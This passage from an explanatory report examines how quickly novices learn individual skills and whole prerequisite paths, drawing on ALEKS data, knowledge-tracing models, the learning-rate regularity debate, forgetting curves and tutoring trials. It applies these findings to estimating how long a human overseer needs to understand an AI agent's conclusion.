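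## How fast novices take one step

An overseer who knows which items she lacks still has to find out how long they will take to learn. That depends on how long people need for one item and how much that time varies between items and between people. Tutoring programs have recorded this for millions of students. ALEKS has data on how often students master an item they are ready for and how many hours they spend. Other programs record every practice opportunity, which is one attempt at a task that uses a given skill, followed by feedback.

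### Success rates and minutes in ALEKS

A student in ALEKS picks an item from her outer fringe, the items she can learn next. She reads a worked example and then gets practice problems of the same type. Uzun and Doble and their co-authors at ALEKS give the scoring rule:

- A right answer adds 1 point, but the second of two right answers in a row adds 2.
- A wrong answer takes away 1 point, unless the score is already 0.
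- Reading another explanation leaves the score unchanged but breaks a run of right answers.

The program usually counts the item as learned once the score reaches 5. A score of 3 is enough if the initial assessment left the item uncertain, or if the student learned it earlier and a later assessment removed it from her knowledge state. After five wrong answers in a row, the program counts the attempt as a failure and suggests a different item.

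A student who starts with two right answers has 3 points. If she slips on the second problem instead, she needs two more right answers to reach 3 points, so one slip adds two problems. A stricter rule would take longer but might be worth it. *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* reports that students held to a higher threshold were less likely to forget what they had learned, although the difference shrank over time.

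The next table shows how attempts to learn an item ended between 2016 and 2019. An attempt is all of a student's work on one item between two assessments.

| Course | Attempts | Learned | Failed | Unfinished | Left after the first example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth-Grade Math | 38.9 million | 80.9% | 4.1% | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Algebra I | 21.8 million | 84.1% | 3.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| College Algebra | 15.7 million | 94.3% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 1.0% |

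Among attempts that ended in either success or failure, between 95 and 98 percent succeeded. This slightly overstates how well students did, because a student who gives up after four wrong answers counts as unfinished and is left out. Uzun and Doble attribute the differences between courses to motivation, since many College Algebra students are adults who want a qualification, whereas sixth graders have no choice. If they are right, a willing overseer should resemble the College Algebra students more than the sixth graders.

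The high success rates fit the claim that students are ready for the items in their outer fringe. They are weaker evidence that the map caused this success, because students could not choose items outside the fringe, so there are no success rates on those items for comparison. In Algebra I, about 8 percent of the 500 most-used items had a success rate below 70 percent. A low rate could mean that the map lacks a prerequisite, that the explanation is poor, or that some of the practice problems are unlike the rest.

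Dividing the average time students spent in a course by the average number of items they learned gives a rough number of minutes per item.

| Course | Students | Average hours | Average items learned | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth-Grade Math | 99,482 | 15.6 | 128.2 | 7 |
| Algebra I | 63,097 | 13.7 | 104.3 | 8 |
| College Algebra | 19,131 | 31.4 | 145.2 | 13 |

These figures only indicate scale. Each is a ratio of two averages, which is not the same as the time a typical student spends on a typical item. The hours also vary widely. In Algebra I, their standard deviation was 16.9 hours, larger than the average. The hours seem to cover everything students did in the program, including assessments and failed attempts. If each of the five assessments in College Algebra took an hour, excluding them would reduce the time per item from 13 minutes to 11. But the figures leave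 out whatever students learned from their teachers in class.

Still, they suggest that someone who has the prerequisites can learn an item of this size in minutes rather than hours. An overseer's items may be a different size, depending on who drew her prerequisite graph.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Minutes per item don't show how a person improves from one problem to the next. Albert Corbett and John Anderson published a model of this in 1995, called Bayesian knowledge tracing, and many tutoring programs use it to decide when a student can move on. It treats mastery of a skill as all or nothing and describes each skill by four probabilities:

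- p, the chance that the student knows the skill at the start
- t, the chance that a student who doesn't know it learns it at a given practice opportunity
- s, the chance of a slip by someone who knows the skill
- g, the chance of a lucky guess by someone who doesn't

After each answer, the program uses Bayes' rule to revise the chance that the student knows the skill:

after a right answer: k = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

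after a wrong answer: k = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

It then allows for the possibility that she has just learned it from the feedback:

new p = k + (1 − k)t

The chance that her next answer is right is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g, using the new p.

Suppose the health board's chair practices calculating what share of flagged people have a disease. Let p = 0.3, t = 0.2, s = 0.1 and g = 0.2. She gets the first problem wrong and the next three right.

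| Problem | Answer | Chance she knew it beforehand | Revised after her answer | After allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 2 | right | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 3 | right | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 4 | right | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If the program stops when it is 95 percent sure, it stops after the fourth problem.

In its most common form, the model uses the same four probabilities for every student, but students would still need very different numbers of problems to learn a skill. With t at 0.2, someone who starts without the skill needs five opportunities on average, but a third of such students have still not learned it after five, and about a tenth have not after ten. Two overseers with the same ability could therefore look like a fast learner and a slow one.

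### The additive factors model

The additive factors model describes gradual improvement instead of a sudden switch. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the chance of a right answer. A chance of 50 percent is 0 on this scale, 65 percent is 0.62, and 80 percent is 1.39. Each extra percentage point covers more of the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where it is harder to gain.

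In the original model, skills differ in how fast people learn them, but people do not differ in how fast they learn. A later version, the individual additive factors model, lets people differ too. For student i and skill k, it says

log-odds of a right answer = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) × T

T is the number of practice opportunities the student has already had on the skill. The first bracket is the starting level, made up of an overall average θ, an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the skill. The second bracket is the learning rate, the gain in log-odds per opportunity, and it has the same three parts.

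A typical learning rate is 0.09 log-odds per opportunity. Going from 65 to 80 percent is a gain of 1.39 − 0.62 = 0.77 log-odds, which takes 0.77 / 0.09, or about 8.5 opportunities. The table shows the same progress in percentages.

| Earlier opportunities | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 65.0% | 67.0% | 70.9% | 74.4% | 79.2% | 80.7% |

The first opportunity adds 2 percentage points and the ninth adds 1.5. These gains are too small to see in a few answers, so researchers need thousands of students to measure them.

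### The case that people learn at similar rates

In 2023, the cognitive psychologist Ken Koedinger and three colleagues used this model to look for unusually fast learners, hoping to learn what these students did differently. They reported that they could hardly find any. Their 27 datasets came from tutoring systems, online courses and educational games, and contained 1.3 million observations of nearly 7,000 learners, from elementary school to college, in mathematics, science, computer science and languages.

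According to the summary in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026), the typical student began at 65 percent and needed about 7.24 opportunities to reach 80 percent, which Koedinger's team counted as mastery. This is fewer than the 8.5 calculated above, probably because each published figure is a separate median across the datasets, so one can't necessarily be calculated from the others.

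The next table compares students at the 25th and 75th percentiles, first for starting level and then for learning rate.

| | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to reach 80%, by starting level | 13 | 4 |
| Opportunities to reach 80%, by learning rate | 8 | 7 |

The gap between these two percentiles was 0.83 log-odds for starting level but only 0.018 log-odds per opportunity for learning rate. A student with the lower starting level and the faster rate would therefore need 0.83 / 0.018, or about 46, opportunities to catch up with a student who had the higher starting level and the slower rate. The corresponding gap between the learning rates of different skills was 0.132, about seven times the gap between students. If that holds for overseers, a forecaster can predict an overseer's pace much better from which item she has to learn than from who she is.

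Koedinger's team checked that the model could detect differences in students' learning rates. It recovered these differences from simulated data in which the team had exaggerated them. In 21 of the 27 datasets, the model fitted better with individual learning rates than without them, so the rates did differ, though apparently not by much.

In The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner*, Koedinger compares learning to a marathon with staggered starts, in which the first person over the line isn't necessarily the fastest. Rates varied more in the six language datasets, which covered skills that depend heavily on memory, such as Chinese vocabulary and the use of "the" in English. Koedinger also limits the claim to well-designed practice with feedback, and thinks people probably learn at different rates when they work from paper with less guidance. The claim therefore doesn't cover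 an overseer who gets a long written justification and no exercises.

Preparation in a related subject may also affect what students know at the start more than how fast they learn. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analyzed more than 612,000 interactions with a general chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students' initial knowledge varied widely, but their learning rate was nearly independent of their preparation in mathematics.

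### Replications by two companies

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, repeated the analysis at Carnegie Learning, which makes the MATHia tutoring system. They used 821,890 observations of over 15,000 students learning six geometry topics in the 2022–2023 school year. The table gives their estimates in log-odds. Each gap is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The last column is a rough calculation from the other figures, assuming the two percentiles are equally far from the average.

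| Topic | Average learning rate | Gap in starting level | Gap in learning rate | How much faster the 75th percentile learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using measures of circles | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.036 | 8% |
| Area of composite figures | 0.16 | 1.07 | 0.006 | 4% |
| Circumference and area of circles | 0.45 | 1.32 | 0.067 | 16% |
| Area of various figures | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.014 | 5% |
| Area of rectangles | 0.39 | 1.06 | 0.080 | 23% |
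| Parts of quadrilaterals and parallelograms | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.118 | 30% |

In all six topics, students again differed much more in where they started than in how fast they improved. But the average learning rates were about two to five times the original study's 0.09. Applying one system's rate to another could therefore produce badly wrong forecasts for every student, even if students learn at similar rates.

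Simpson and colleagues also found that the model estimated the average starting level very imprecisely, and they did not fully understand why. They concluded that "all is not well" with the model when it is applied to their data.

Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, using data from their employer, Campus AI. Students upload their own documents to the company's app, and a language model picks out the skills and writes the exercises. This is closer to an overseer's situation, because an AI agent could do the same with the papers for a decision. After filtering, the data contained 366,127 practice opportunities from 7,161 students.

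The typical student needed 7.22 opportunities to reach 80 percent. Students at the 25th percentile of starting level needed 12.2, and those at the 75th needed 2.8. For learning rate, the corresponding figures were 8.3 and 7.0. Students learned rules and procedures slightly more slowly than facts and concepts.

This replication is weaker than its size suggests. Most skills had only one student, so the model could not separate a fast learner from an easy skill. The median student practiced just three skills. With so little evidence about a student, the model pulls its estimate toward the average, which makes students look more alike. Beauchesne and colleagues also measured success only on the app's own exercises. Teachers who reviewed 446 of those exercises rated 86.5 percent of them good.

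### The case against

In *Critique of Paper*, Justin Skycak argues that the 2023 study measured the wrong thing and described it misleadingly. He has a commercial interest in a mathematics tutoring system, though the companies that replicated the result also have their own products.

Skycak first objects to the word "similar". Learners at the 75th percentile gained about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy per opportunity, and those at the 25th gained 1.7. Koedinger's team saw a difference of less than one point, but the ratio is 1.5. Skycak says the ratio rises to 2 in log-odds, which he considers the fairer scale, and adds that learners at the 75th percentile are still far below the people we think of as gifted.

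A ratio of 2 is hard to reconcile with the other published figures. Someone who learns twice as fast from the same start should need half as many opportunities, but the study reports 7 for faster learners and 8 for slower ones. If the middle half of students spans 0.018 around an average of 0.09, the ratio between the ends of that range is about 1.2. These figures are all medians over very different datasets, so no single ratio describes the study well, but most of them imply a ratio below 2.

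His second complaint is more serious. In these datasets, students typically began to practice after a lesson or some reading. The model's starting level therefore includes whatever they had just learned from that instruction, and the study attributes it to prior knowledge. Skycak gives two students based on the published figures:

- Student A is at 75 percent after the lesson and reaches 80 percent in about 3.5 problems. That is a gain of 0.29 in log-odds, or 0.08 per problem.
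- Student B is at 55 percent after the same lesson and reaches 80 percent in 13 problems. That is a gain of 1.19, or 0.09 per problem.

The model gives B a slightly higher learning rate than A. If both knew nothing about the topic before the lesson, most people would say that A learned it faster. Nobody tested the students before the lesson, so the data can't show whether A and B knew nothing about the topic.

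Skycak supports this with his own teaching experience. He tutored one boy in calculus for an hour a week for about a year, and the boy got the top score of 5 in a national exam after doing about 400 problems. The five students in his accelerated class each did about 4,000 problems and averaged 3.6. However, Skycak chose the boy as an extreme case and had already talked about mathematics with him every week for three years. He also cites laboratory studies in which people with more working memory learned to sort things into categories faster. These studies are better evidence that speed differs for reasons other than preparation.

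Someone replied to Skycak that students learn up to six times less from reading and videos than from practice, so the lesson can't account for much of the difference. Skycak agrees that most learning comes from solving problems, but he says a few students turn reading into practice by inventing examples and testing each formula as they go.

The ALEKS data somewhat support the idea that explanations matter. Going from 27 percent, the success rate in the first outer layer, to 80 percent at 0.09 per opportunity would take about 26 problems. ALEKS students spent roughly eight minutes per item in Algebra I, so 26 problems would leave them 18 seconds for each. They probably learned much of the material from the worked example before they answered anything. Alternatively, people may improve faster on their first few problems than the model's straight line allows. The comparison also mixes different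 systems and standards of mastery, so it is only suggestive.

Skycak offers a way to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that people may learn at similar rates when a course divides its material into pieces small enough for all of them. Fast learners could then have learned larger pieces if the course had offered them. This is plausible because the pieces in these datasets are small. One dataset on fractions alone has 194 skills, while the average Sixth-Grade Math course in ALEKS has 385 items for the whole year. So we can't assume that students who need seven opportunities per skill would also need seven per item on an overseer's map.

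### How the choice of data changes the answer

Lee and colleagues found that the estimated spread in learning rate depends on which answers are included, a problem that neither side had raised. They first refitted the model to 26 of the original 27 datasets and closely reproduced the published results. They then refitted it to 20 datasets using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The estimated spread in starting level changed by a median of only −1.5 percent, but the estimated spread in learning rate rose by a median of 118 percent.

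This is partly because practice records vary greatly in length. Most students try a skill only a few times, but a few make dozens or even hundreds of attempts. In one online college course, 16 percent of the records held 80 percent of the answers. People tend to improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line fitted to 300 attempts is much flatter than one fitted to the first ten. The number of attempts also depends on ability, because many tutoring systems let students stop once they reach mastery and give more practice to those who struggle.

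Lee and colleagues could fit short and long records separately in nine datasets, and the spread in learning rate was larger in the short records in all nine. The table shows the results for a middle school geometry course with 123 students. The last two columns follow from the others if learning rates have the bell-shaped distribution the model assumes.

| Records used | Average learning rate | Standard deviation between students | Opportunities from 65% to 80%, 25th percentile | Opportunities from 65% to 80%, 75th percentile |
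|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts or fewer | 0.284 | 0.095 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| More than ten attempts | 0.127 | 0.013 | 6.5 | 5.6 |

In the short records, the faster students learn about 1.6 times as fast as the slower ones, and in the long records about 1.15 times. Selecting short records also selects certain kinds of student and skill, so Lee and colleagues don't claim that the larger figure is the true one. They conclude that it is still unclear how much people differ. Their objection also applies to the MATHia replication, because it used the same model on the same kind of data.

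It applies less clearly to Campus AI, where the app chose exercises largely without regard to how well a student was doing, and the analysis excluded attempts after the 30th. But the amount of practice still depended on how long each student kept using the app.

### Forecasting one unfamiliar learner

Under the additive factors model, a forecast for one person and one item is

opportunities to reach 80% = (1.39 − current log-odds) / learning rate

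The next table applies this to three starting levels, with an average learning rate of 0.09. The middle column assumes that faster learners are about 1.2 times as fast as slower ones, which fits the 2023 study. The last column assumes Skycak's factor of 2, with rates from 0.06 to 0.12.

| Right answers now | Everyone learns at 0.09 | Rates differ by a factor of 1.2 | Rates differ by a factor of 2 |
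|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 18 to 22 | 15 to 30 |
| 65% | 9 | 8 to 9 | 6 to 13 |
| 75% | 3 | 3 to 4 | 2 to 5 |

Her starting level matters more than her learning rate even in the last column. If Koedinger's team is right, a forecaster can use the average rate for the item and concentrate on finding out where the overseer starts. *An Integrated Platform for Studying Learning with Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025) concludes from the same study that every learner can learn anything with enough practice and support. That goes well beyond the data, which cover courses up to college level and don't show how long a difficult subject would take.

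If Skycak is right, a test given before any explanation will miss differences in how quickly people learn. Two overseers who both score zero on a test about false-positive rates may score 75 and 55 percent after the same five-minute explanation. The forecaster should therefore explain the first item, test the overseer on a few problems, and only then predict how much practice she needs. An overseer's learning rate on school algebra might also be a poor guide to her rate on more abstract material, where Skycak thinks people differ more.

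Lee and colleagues' results support giving a range. Until someone measures learning rates under equal conditions, a cautious assumption is that a fairly fast learner learns twice as fast as a fairly slow one, though exceptional people may fall outside this range.

It is hard to judge the overseer's pace from watching her learn one item. In the earlier example of Bayesian knowledge tracing, the number of opportunities before a person learns a skill averages 5, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Averaging over ten similar items reduces the uncertainty to about 1.4. Someone with thirty missing items could use the first ten to predict how long the other twenty will take. The chair, who is missing two, will probably have learned both before anyone can tell whether she is fast or slow, so the average for each item is about the best forecast available.

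## How long a whole path takes

The simplest way to forecast the time for a whole path is to multiply the number of missing items by the average minutes per item. By this estimate, an overseer who lacks 20 items that take 15 minutes each needs five hours. But people fail some attempts, forget some of what they learn, and struggle to combine many new ideas at once, so the path takes longer and may have to stretch over several days.

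### Failed attempts add time

For elementary school mathematics in ALEKS, Doignon and Falmagne give a median success rate of 93 percent on items in the outer fringe, estimated from about 1.9 million attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of learning 20 items in a row without a single failure would be

0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.23

Learners who fail an item can try it again, so the three quarters who fail at least one can still reach the conclusion. An item would take 1/0.93, or about 1.075, attempts on average, so the 20 items would take about 21.5 attempts, and the five hours would become about five hours and 23 minutes. Only about 7 percent of learners would need four or more extra attempts.

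Failures probably aren't independent. If an overseer fails an item because the map lacks a prerequisite, she will keep failing until someone finds the gap. This calculation therefore underestimates the chance of a long delay. The ALEKS averages of 7 to 13 minutes per item seem to include failed attempts, so adding time for ordinary failures would count it twice.

The 23 percent matters more when nobody checks whether the learner is keeping up. Suppose an agent explains 20 steps in one briefing without asking the overseer a question. If she misses the fourth step, neither of them notices, and she can't follow anything that depends on it. Her chance of following the whole argument is probably below 23 percent, because the 93 percent comes from students who had practice and feedback on every item. If the agent gave her a short problem after each step, she would lose a few minutes to a missed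 step instead of the rest of the explanation.

### What people forget on the way

In *Forgetting curves and testing effect in an adaptive learning and assessment system*, Matayoshi, Granziol and colleagues measured how quickly ALEKS students forget what they have learned. They used progress assessments, which students take at intervals during a course to confirm recent learning. Four of the five researchers worked for the system's owner.

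In 286,345 of these assessments, the first question covered an item in the student's inner fringe, so she had not yet learned anything that required it. In another 72,045, the extra problem happened to cover an item that the student had learned earlier, whether or not she had since built on it. For both groups the researchers fitted a curve for the chance of a right answer t days after the student learned the item:

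R(t) = a + (1 − a) × b / (1 + t)^β

Here a is the level at which the curve flattens out, b sets how far above that level it starts, and β sets how quickly it falls. The estimates were a = 0.55, b = 0.56 and β = 0.59 for inner-fringe items, and 0.64, 0.42 and 0.58 for the extra problems. The table gives the chances calculated from these values.

| Days since learning | 0 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
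| Items in the inner fringe | 80% | 72% | 62% | 60% | 58% | 57% |
| Any item learned earlier | 79% | 74% | 69% | 67% | 66% | 65% |

Most of the loss comes in the first week. The starting level of 80 percent is roughly what we would expect if every student still knew the item but made a careless error a fifth of the time. If careless errors stay at that rate, about 70 percent of students still know an inner-fringe item after two months, and slightly more than 80 percent still know an item from the broader group.

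Uzun, Doble and their co-authors later measured retention layer by layer, using 8.4 million extra problems on items students had already learned. After about ten weeks, students answered correctly about 60 percent of the time in the first inner layer, 67 percent in the second, and 80 percent in the fifth and deeper layers. The retention curve was almost flat in the deepest layers.

They suggest that learning new material gives students practice with the older items underneath it. This is plausible, but the deeper items may also be easier, and students with many inner layers may be stronger. We can't tell these explanations apart from the curves.

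The overseer learns the conclusion of an agent's argument last, so at first it always lies in her inner fringe and is therefore among the items she is most likely to forget. The shape of the map may also matter. In a single chain of seven items, the first item ends up in the seventh inner layer. If the target instead has six unrelated prerequisites, all six end up in the second layer. Both paths have seven steps, but if later practice protects earlier items, the overseer should retain the chain better.

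### Reviews and calendar time

Suppose the overseer learns her 20 items and votes a week later. Judging by the curve for the broader group, she will have forgotten roughly three of them, and if one of those is essential, she can no longer follow the conclusion. She needs a review to find out which ones she has forgotten.

Progress assessments serve this purpose in ALEKS, and a student can regain a forgotten item with as few as two correct answers. Uzun and Doble argue that these tests also strengthen memory. They cite experiments outside ALEKS in which people remembered material better after having to recall it, and others in which mixing topics worked better than practicing one topic at a time.

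But a test without explanations may not help everyone. Matayoshi and colleagues looked at 644,462 initial assessments in which a student received the same type of problem twice. Overall, students did better the second time. The top tenth of students by score improved, while the bottom tenth did worse and chose "I don't know" more often. The ranking may exaggerate this contrast, because the score counted the second answer but not the first. Even so, a novice who fails a review question probably needs to see the explanation again.

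The following schedule for 20 items shows how reviews affect the calendar. It assumes that each review question takes two minutes and that relearning an item takes half as long as learning it.

| Task | When | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Learn 20 items, including repeated attempts | Days 1 to 5 | 5 hours 23 minutes |
| Answer one review question on each item | Day 12 | 40 minutes |
| Relearn three forgotten items | Day 12 | 22 minutes |

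The whole path takes less than six and a half hours of study, but those hours are now spread over 12 days. Doing it all in one day would save little study time, and the review would no longer show what she will remember a week later.

An overseer who makes only one decision could avoid most of this by voting right after she learns the material, with her notes in front of her. Someone who supervises the same agent for years can't, so her estimate should include time for regular reviews.

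### Holding several new ideas at once

Even if the overseer remembers every prerequisite, she may be unable to think about them all at once. *A Dual-SOM Learner Model of Instructional Efficiency within Cognitive Load Theory* (Revithis, 2026) summarizes research showing that working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, can process only a few chunks at a time. A chunk is anything the person handles as a single unit, so how much it contains depends on what she already knows. A statistician treats "false-positive rate" as one chunk, while the health board's chair may have to think separately about who is healthy, who the test flags, and which group the percentage refers to.

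Cognitive load theory divides the burden on working memory into two main parts. Intrinsic load comes from the number of elements a person must consider together, given what she knows, and extraneous load comes from poor presentation. If the agent reads out the figures, the chair has to remember that the scan finds 90 tumors while she works out that it wrongly flags 4,995 healthy people. If the agent writes both numbers down, she only has to compare them. Her explanatory distance is the same either way, but the written explanation is much easier to follow.

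Step counts don't measure this difficulty. In the chain of seven, each item after the first builds directly on only the one before it. In the map with six unrelated prerequisites, the learner must combine six things she has only just learned at the last step. Depth is even more misleading, because the second map is shallow and so looks easy.

A mapmaker could look for such steps by counting how many of an item's direct prerequisites are new to the learner. If six are too many, the agent could teach one intermediate idea that combines three of them, then another that combines the other three, and then the conclusion. The path grows from seven steps to nine but may take less time. The learner could instead practice the six items until each feels like a single idea, which would take more days.

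Revithis proposes finding difficult points from past learners' records. One neural network groups learners by their scores on each topic, and another by the mental effort they reported. If people who take one topic before another tend to do badly, the map may be missing a prerequisite arrow. High scores with high effort would suggest that learners manage a topic only with strain. The paper illustrates these uses with hypothetical courses, so the combined method still needs a trial with real learners.

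### A statistics course in half the time

The time people need for a whole course already includes the effects of failures, forgetting and overload, so these don't have to be modeled separately. One of the clearest measurements comes from the Open Learning Initiative, a Carnegie Mellon University project that publishes free online courses. *The Open Learning Initiative* (Lovett, Meyer and Thille, 2008) reports a test of the project's introductory statistics course at Carnegie Mellon. The course shows students how its topics fit together and has frequent exercises with immediate feedback.

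In spring 2007, about 200 students who had registered for statistics were offered an accelerated version of the course. Of the 68 who volunteered, 22 were randomly chosen to take it. Another 42 volunteers took the ordinary course as the comparison group. Both groups took exams matched for difficulty, as well as a standard 40-question test of statistical reasoning before and after the course.

| | Accelerated course | Ordinary course |
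|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Class meetings | two 50-minute meetings a week | four 50-minute meetings a week |
| Total class time | 13 hours | 50 hours |
| Students who took the final exam | 21 of 22 | 40 of 42 |
| Reasoning test before the course | 55% | 50% |
| Reasoning test after the course | 73% | 53% |

The two groups did equally well in the course exams. To see whether the accelerated students were cramming, Lovett and colleagues asked 15 of them and 18 of the others to record their study time for six days. Both groups averaged well under three hours a week outside class. If those six days were typical, the whole course took at most about 37 hours for the accelerated students and 95 for the others.

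The random choice makes this a fair comparison between volunteers, but the comparison group did suspiciously badly on the reasoning test. It gained only 3 percentage points, and 11 of its members scored lower at the end than at the beginning, while a national sample of 488 students gained 8 points. Perhaps some of the comparison group made little effort on a test that didn't count. The accelerated group still gained 10 points more than the national sample, though the students in that sample were at other colleges.

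It is also unclear which part of the course saved the time. The teacher planned each class around automatic reports on what students found difficult. In two earlier trials, students used the online course over a full 15-week semester without regular teaching, and did as well in their exams as students in the ordinary course. Those trials support the quality of the online material but don't show that it saves time without a teacher.

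Lovett and colleagues retested a few students the next autumn. The six from the accelerated course averaged 72 percent on the reasoning test, compared with 70 percent when the course ended seven months earlier. The five from the ordinary course averaged 67 percent after five months, compared with 66 percent before. Retention looks far better here than in the ALEKS forgetting curves, but only 11 of the 60 invited took part, and those who remembered more may have been keener to return. The test also measures general reasoning, which may last longer than the ability to carry out a particular procedure.

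### Training Navy technicians in 16 weeks

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for a much longer course that taught new Navy recruits to run and repair computer networks. The developers of its Digital Tutor auditioned experts as one-on-one tutors, chose 24, and copied their methods into software. The program sets a problem on a real computer system, follows what the learner does, and asks why. It rarely gives a correct answer or a direct hint. A learner moves on after showing that she understands the idea and can apply it.

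The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center funded by the US government, evaluated the program for DARPA. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) describes the main test, which compared three groups of 12. One group had completed the 16-week Digital Tutor course, another had completed 35 weeks of classroom and laboratory training, and the third had an average of 9.6 years of experience. The tutor group spent six hours a day with the program and two in a study hall, or about 640 hours in total if each week had five days. The classroom group had about 1,400 hours.

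Each group formed teams of three, which spent two and a half days repairing faults like those that ships had reported to engineers on shore. The next table combines their results with figures from *DARPA Digital Tutor* (Morrison and Fletcher, 2012), an earlier account of the same test.

| | Digital Tutor | Experienced technicians | Classroom course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 140 | 100 | 87 |
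| Share of attempted problems solved | 74% | 52% | 38% |
| Unnecessary steps per problem | 0.48 | 1.24 | 1.43 |
| Chance of leaving a harmful change | 14% | 41% | 33% |

The groups were not randomly assigned, but selection seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The classroom group was the first 12 of 30 students to pass a certification exam and graduate, and commanders picked the experienced technicians as especially capable. Scores on a general aptitude test were also similar. However, the 12 tutor graduates came from two classes of 20, and if they were the best students in those classes, the comparison favored the tutor.

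The two reports give different effect sizes for the same troubleshooting exercise. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The lead over the experienced technicians is 0.85 in the earlier report and 4.19 in the later one, and the lead over the classroom group is 1.13 in one and 7.98 in the other.

The reports seem to have divided by different standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 5, the tutor teams averaged 3.78 per problem and the experienced teams 2.00, with standard deviations of 1.91 and 2.26. Dividing the difference of 1.78 by the combined standard deviation of about 2.09 gives an effect size of 0.85. The larger effect sizes apparently come from the total scores of the four teams in each group, which varied much less than the scores on single problems. The share of problems solved is easier to interpret than any of these effect sizes.

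An earlier test avoided the problem of teams by having students work individually on 15 faults. It compared 20 students who had completed the seven weeks of the tutor then available with 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course. The tutor students averaged 26.6 points out of 75, and the classroom graduates averaged 5.7. The tutor students had learned much more in less than half the time, though they were still far from perfect.

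The tutor teams did no better than the classroom teams in an exercise on computer security. The experienced teams found and corrected 69 percent of the violations, compared with 44 percent for the tutor teams and 45 percent for the classroom teams. With so few teams, these differences were not statistically significant. The developers had lost the expert who was supposed to tutor this subject, and much of the security training consisted of lectures. That may explain the weak result, though experience could also matter more in security than in repair.

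Fletcher and Morrison also cite Sherlock, a program that teaches US Air Force technicians to repair electronic test equipment. After 20 to 25 hours with it, technicians improved on rare and difficult faults about as much as they would have in four years at work. A technician may meet a rare fault only a few times a year, so four years at work can include very little relevant practice. An overseer's years in a profession are therefore a poor guide to how long she would need to learn something specific.

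The training was short, but the Digital Tutor took years to build. Its developers tested each segment on students and revised it until it worked. An AI agent that needs a decision by Friday can't develop its explanation this way, so an estimate based on the tutor would probably be too optimistic.

### AI tutors and unaided tests

In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues tested an AI tutor with 194 introductory physics students at Harvard University. The students studied one topic with the tutor at home and another in a class built around problem solving and discussion, and a random draw decided which group started with the tutor. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, in a median of 49 minutes compared with 60 minutes in class.

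The result is impressive because the class already used methods that tend to work better than lectures. But each lesson lasted about an hour and students took the test soon afterwards, so the trial provides little evidence about a path of many lessons or about forgetting. The teachers had also planned the sequence of questions and given the AI worked solutions, help that an agent explaining its own new conclusion would not have.

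In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, also from 2025, Bastani and colleagues report that a different kind of AI help made students worse. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practiced mathematics. Some could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others had a version with teachers' hints and instructions not to give away answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

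| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 127% higher | about the same |

The practice scores would have been badly misleading as evidence of understanding. Students with the ordinary chatbot seemed to be ahead, probably because many had asked it for the answer. The safeguards prevented most of the harm, but even a 127 percent improvement in practice led to no clear improvement in the exam.

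An overseer who answers every question correctly while the agent is helping her may therefore understand very little of its proposal. The board should test her on new problems only after the agent's help has ended, preferably a few days later. This applies even if she will always have the agent beside her, because her job includes noticing when it is wrong, and she can't depend on its own answers for that.

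### Does teaching from a map work better?

The statistics course, the Digital Tutor and the Harvard trial combined a planned order with exercises, feedback and other help, so they don't show how much a prerequisite map contributes. ALEKS follows its map much more strictly, because students can choose only items in their outer fringe. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of ALEKS on learning* (Fang et al., 2019) pooled earlier evaluations and found that students who used ALEKS learned about as much as students in ordinary classes.

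This is disappointing for anyone who hoped that an accurate map would make learning much faster, but it does not show that maps are useless. A class has a teacher who can notice confusion, and ALEKS may have made up for the lack of one with better sequencing. Ordinary courses also follow a rough prerequisite order, so the comparison is between a detailed personal map and a rough shared one.

To isolate the effect of the map, researchers would have to keep everything else the same. Two groups could use the same software, explanations and practice problems. The program would offer the first group only items in each student's outer fringe and take the second through the items in textbook order. Researchers could then compare how many hours each group needed to reach the same target and how much each remembered a month later.

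A personal map should help most when people have unusual gaps. Students in one class have mostly taken the same courses before, whereas overseers may come from teaching, law or accounting. A fixed course would use much of their time on things they already know, and might skip something that only one of them lacks. So far, this is only an argument for expecting larger benefits for overseers than for students.

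Maps may also help decide who should take a course. Until 2006, the University of Illinois used the ACT, a general college admission test, to place new students in mathematics courses. Many were unprepared and withdrew. In 2007 the university switched to an ALEKS assessment of the material that students need before calculus. Doignon and Falmagne compare the number of withdrawals after the switch with the number in 2006.

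| Course | Change by 2007 | Change by 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Business Calculus | −57% | −19% |
| Calculus I | −49% | −81% |
| Calculus I for students with experience | −67% | −42% |

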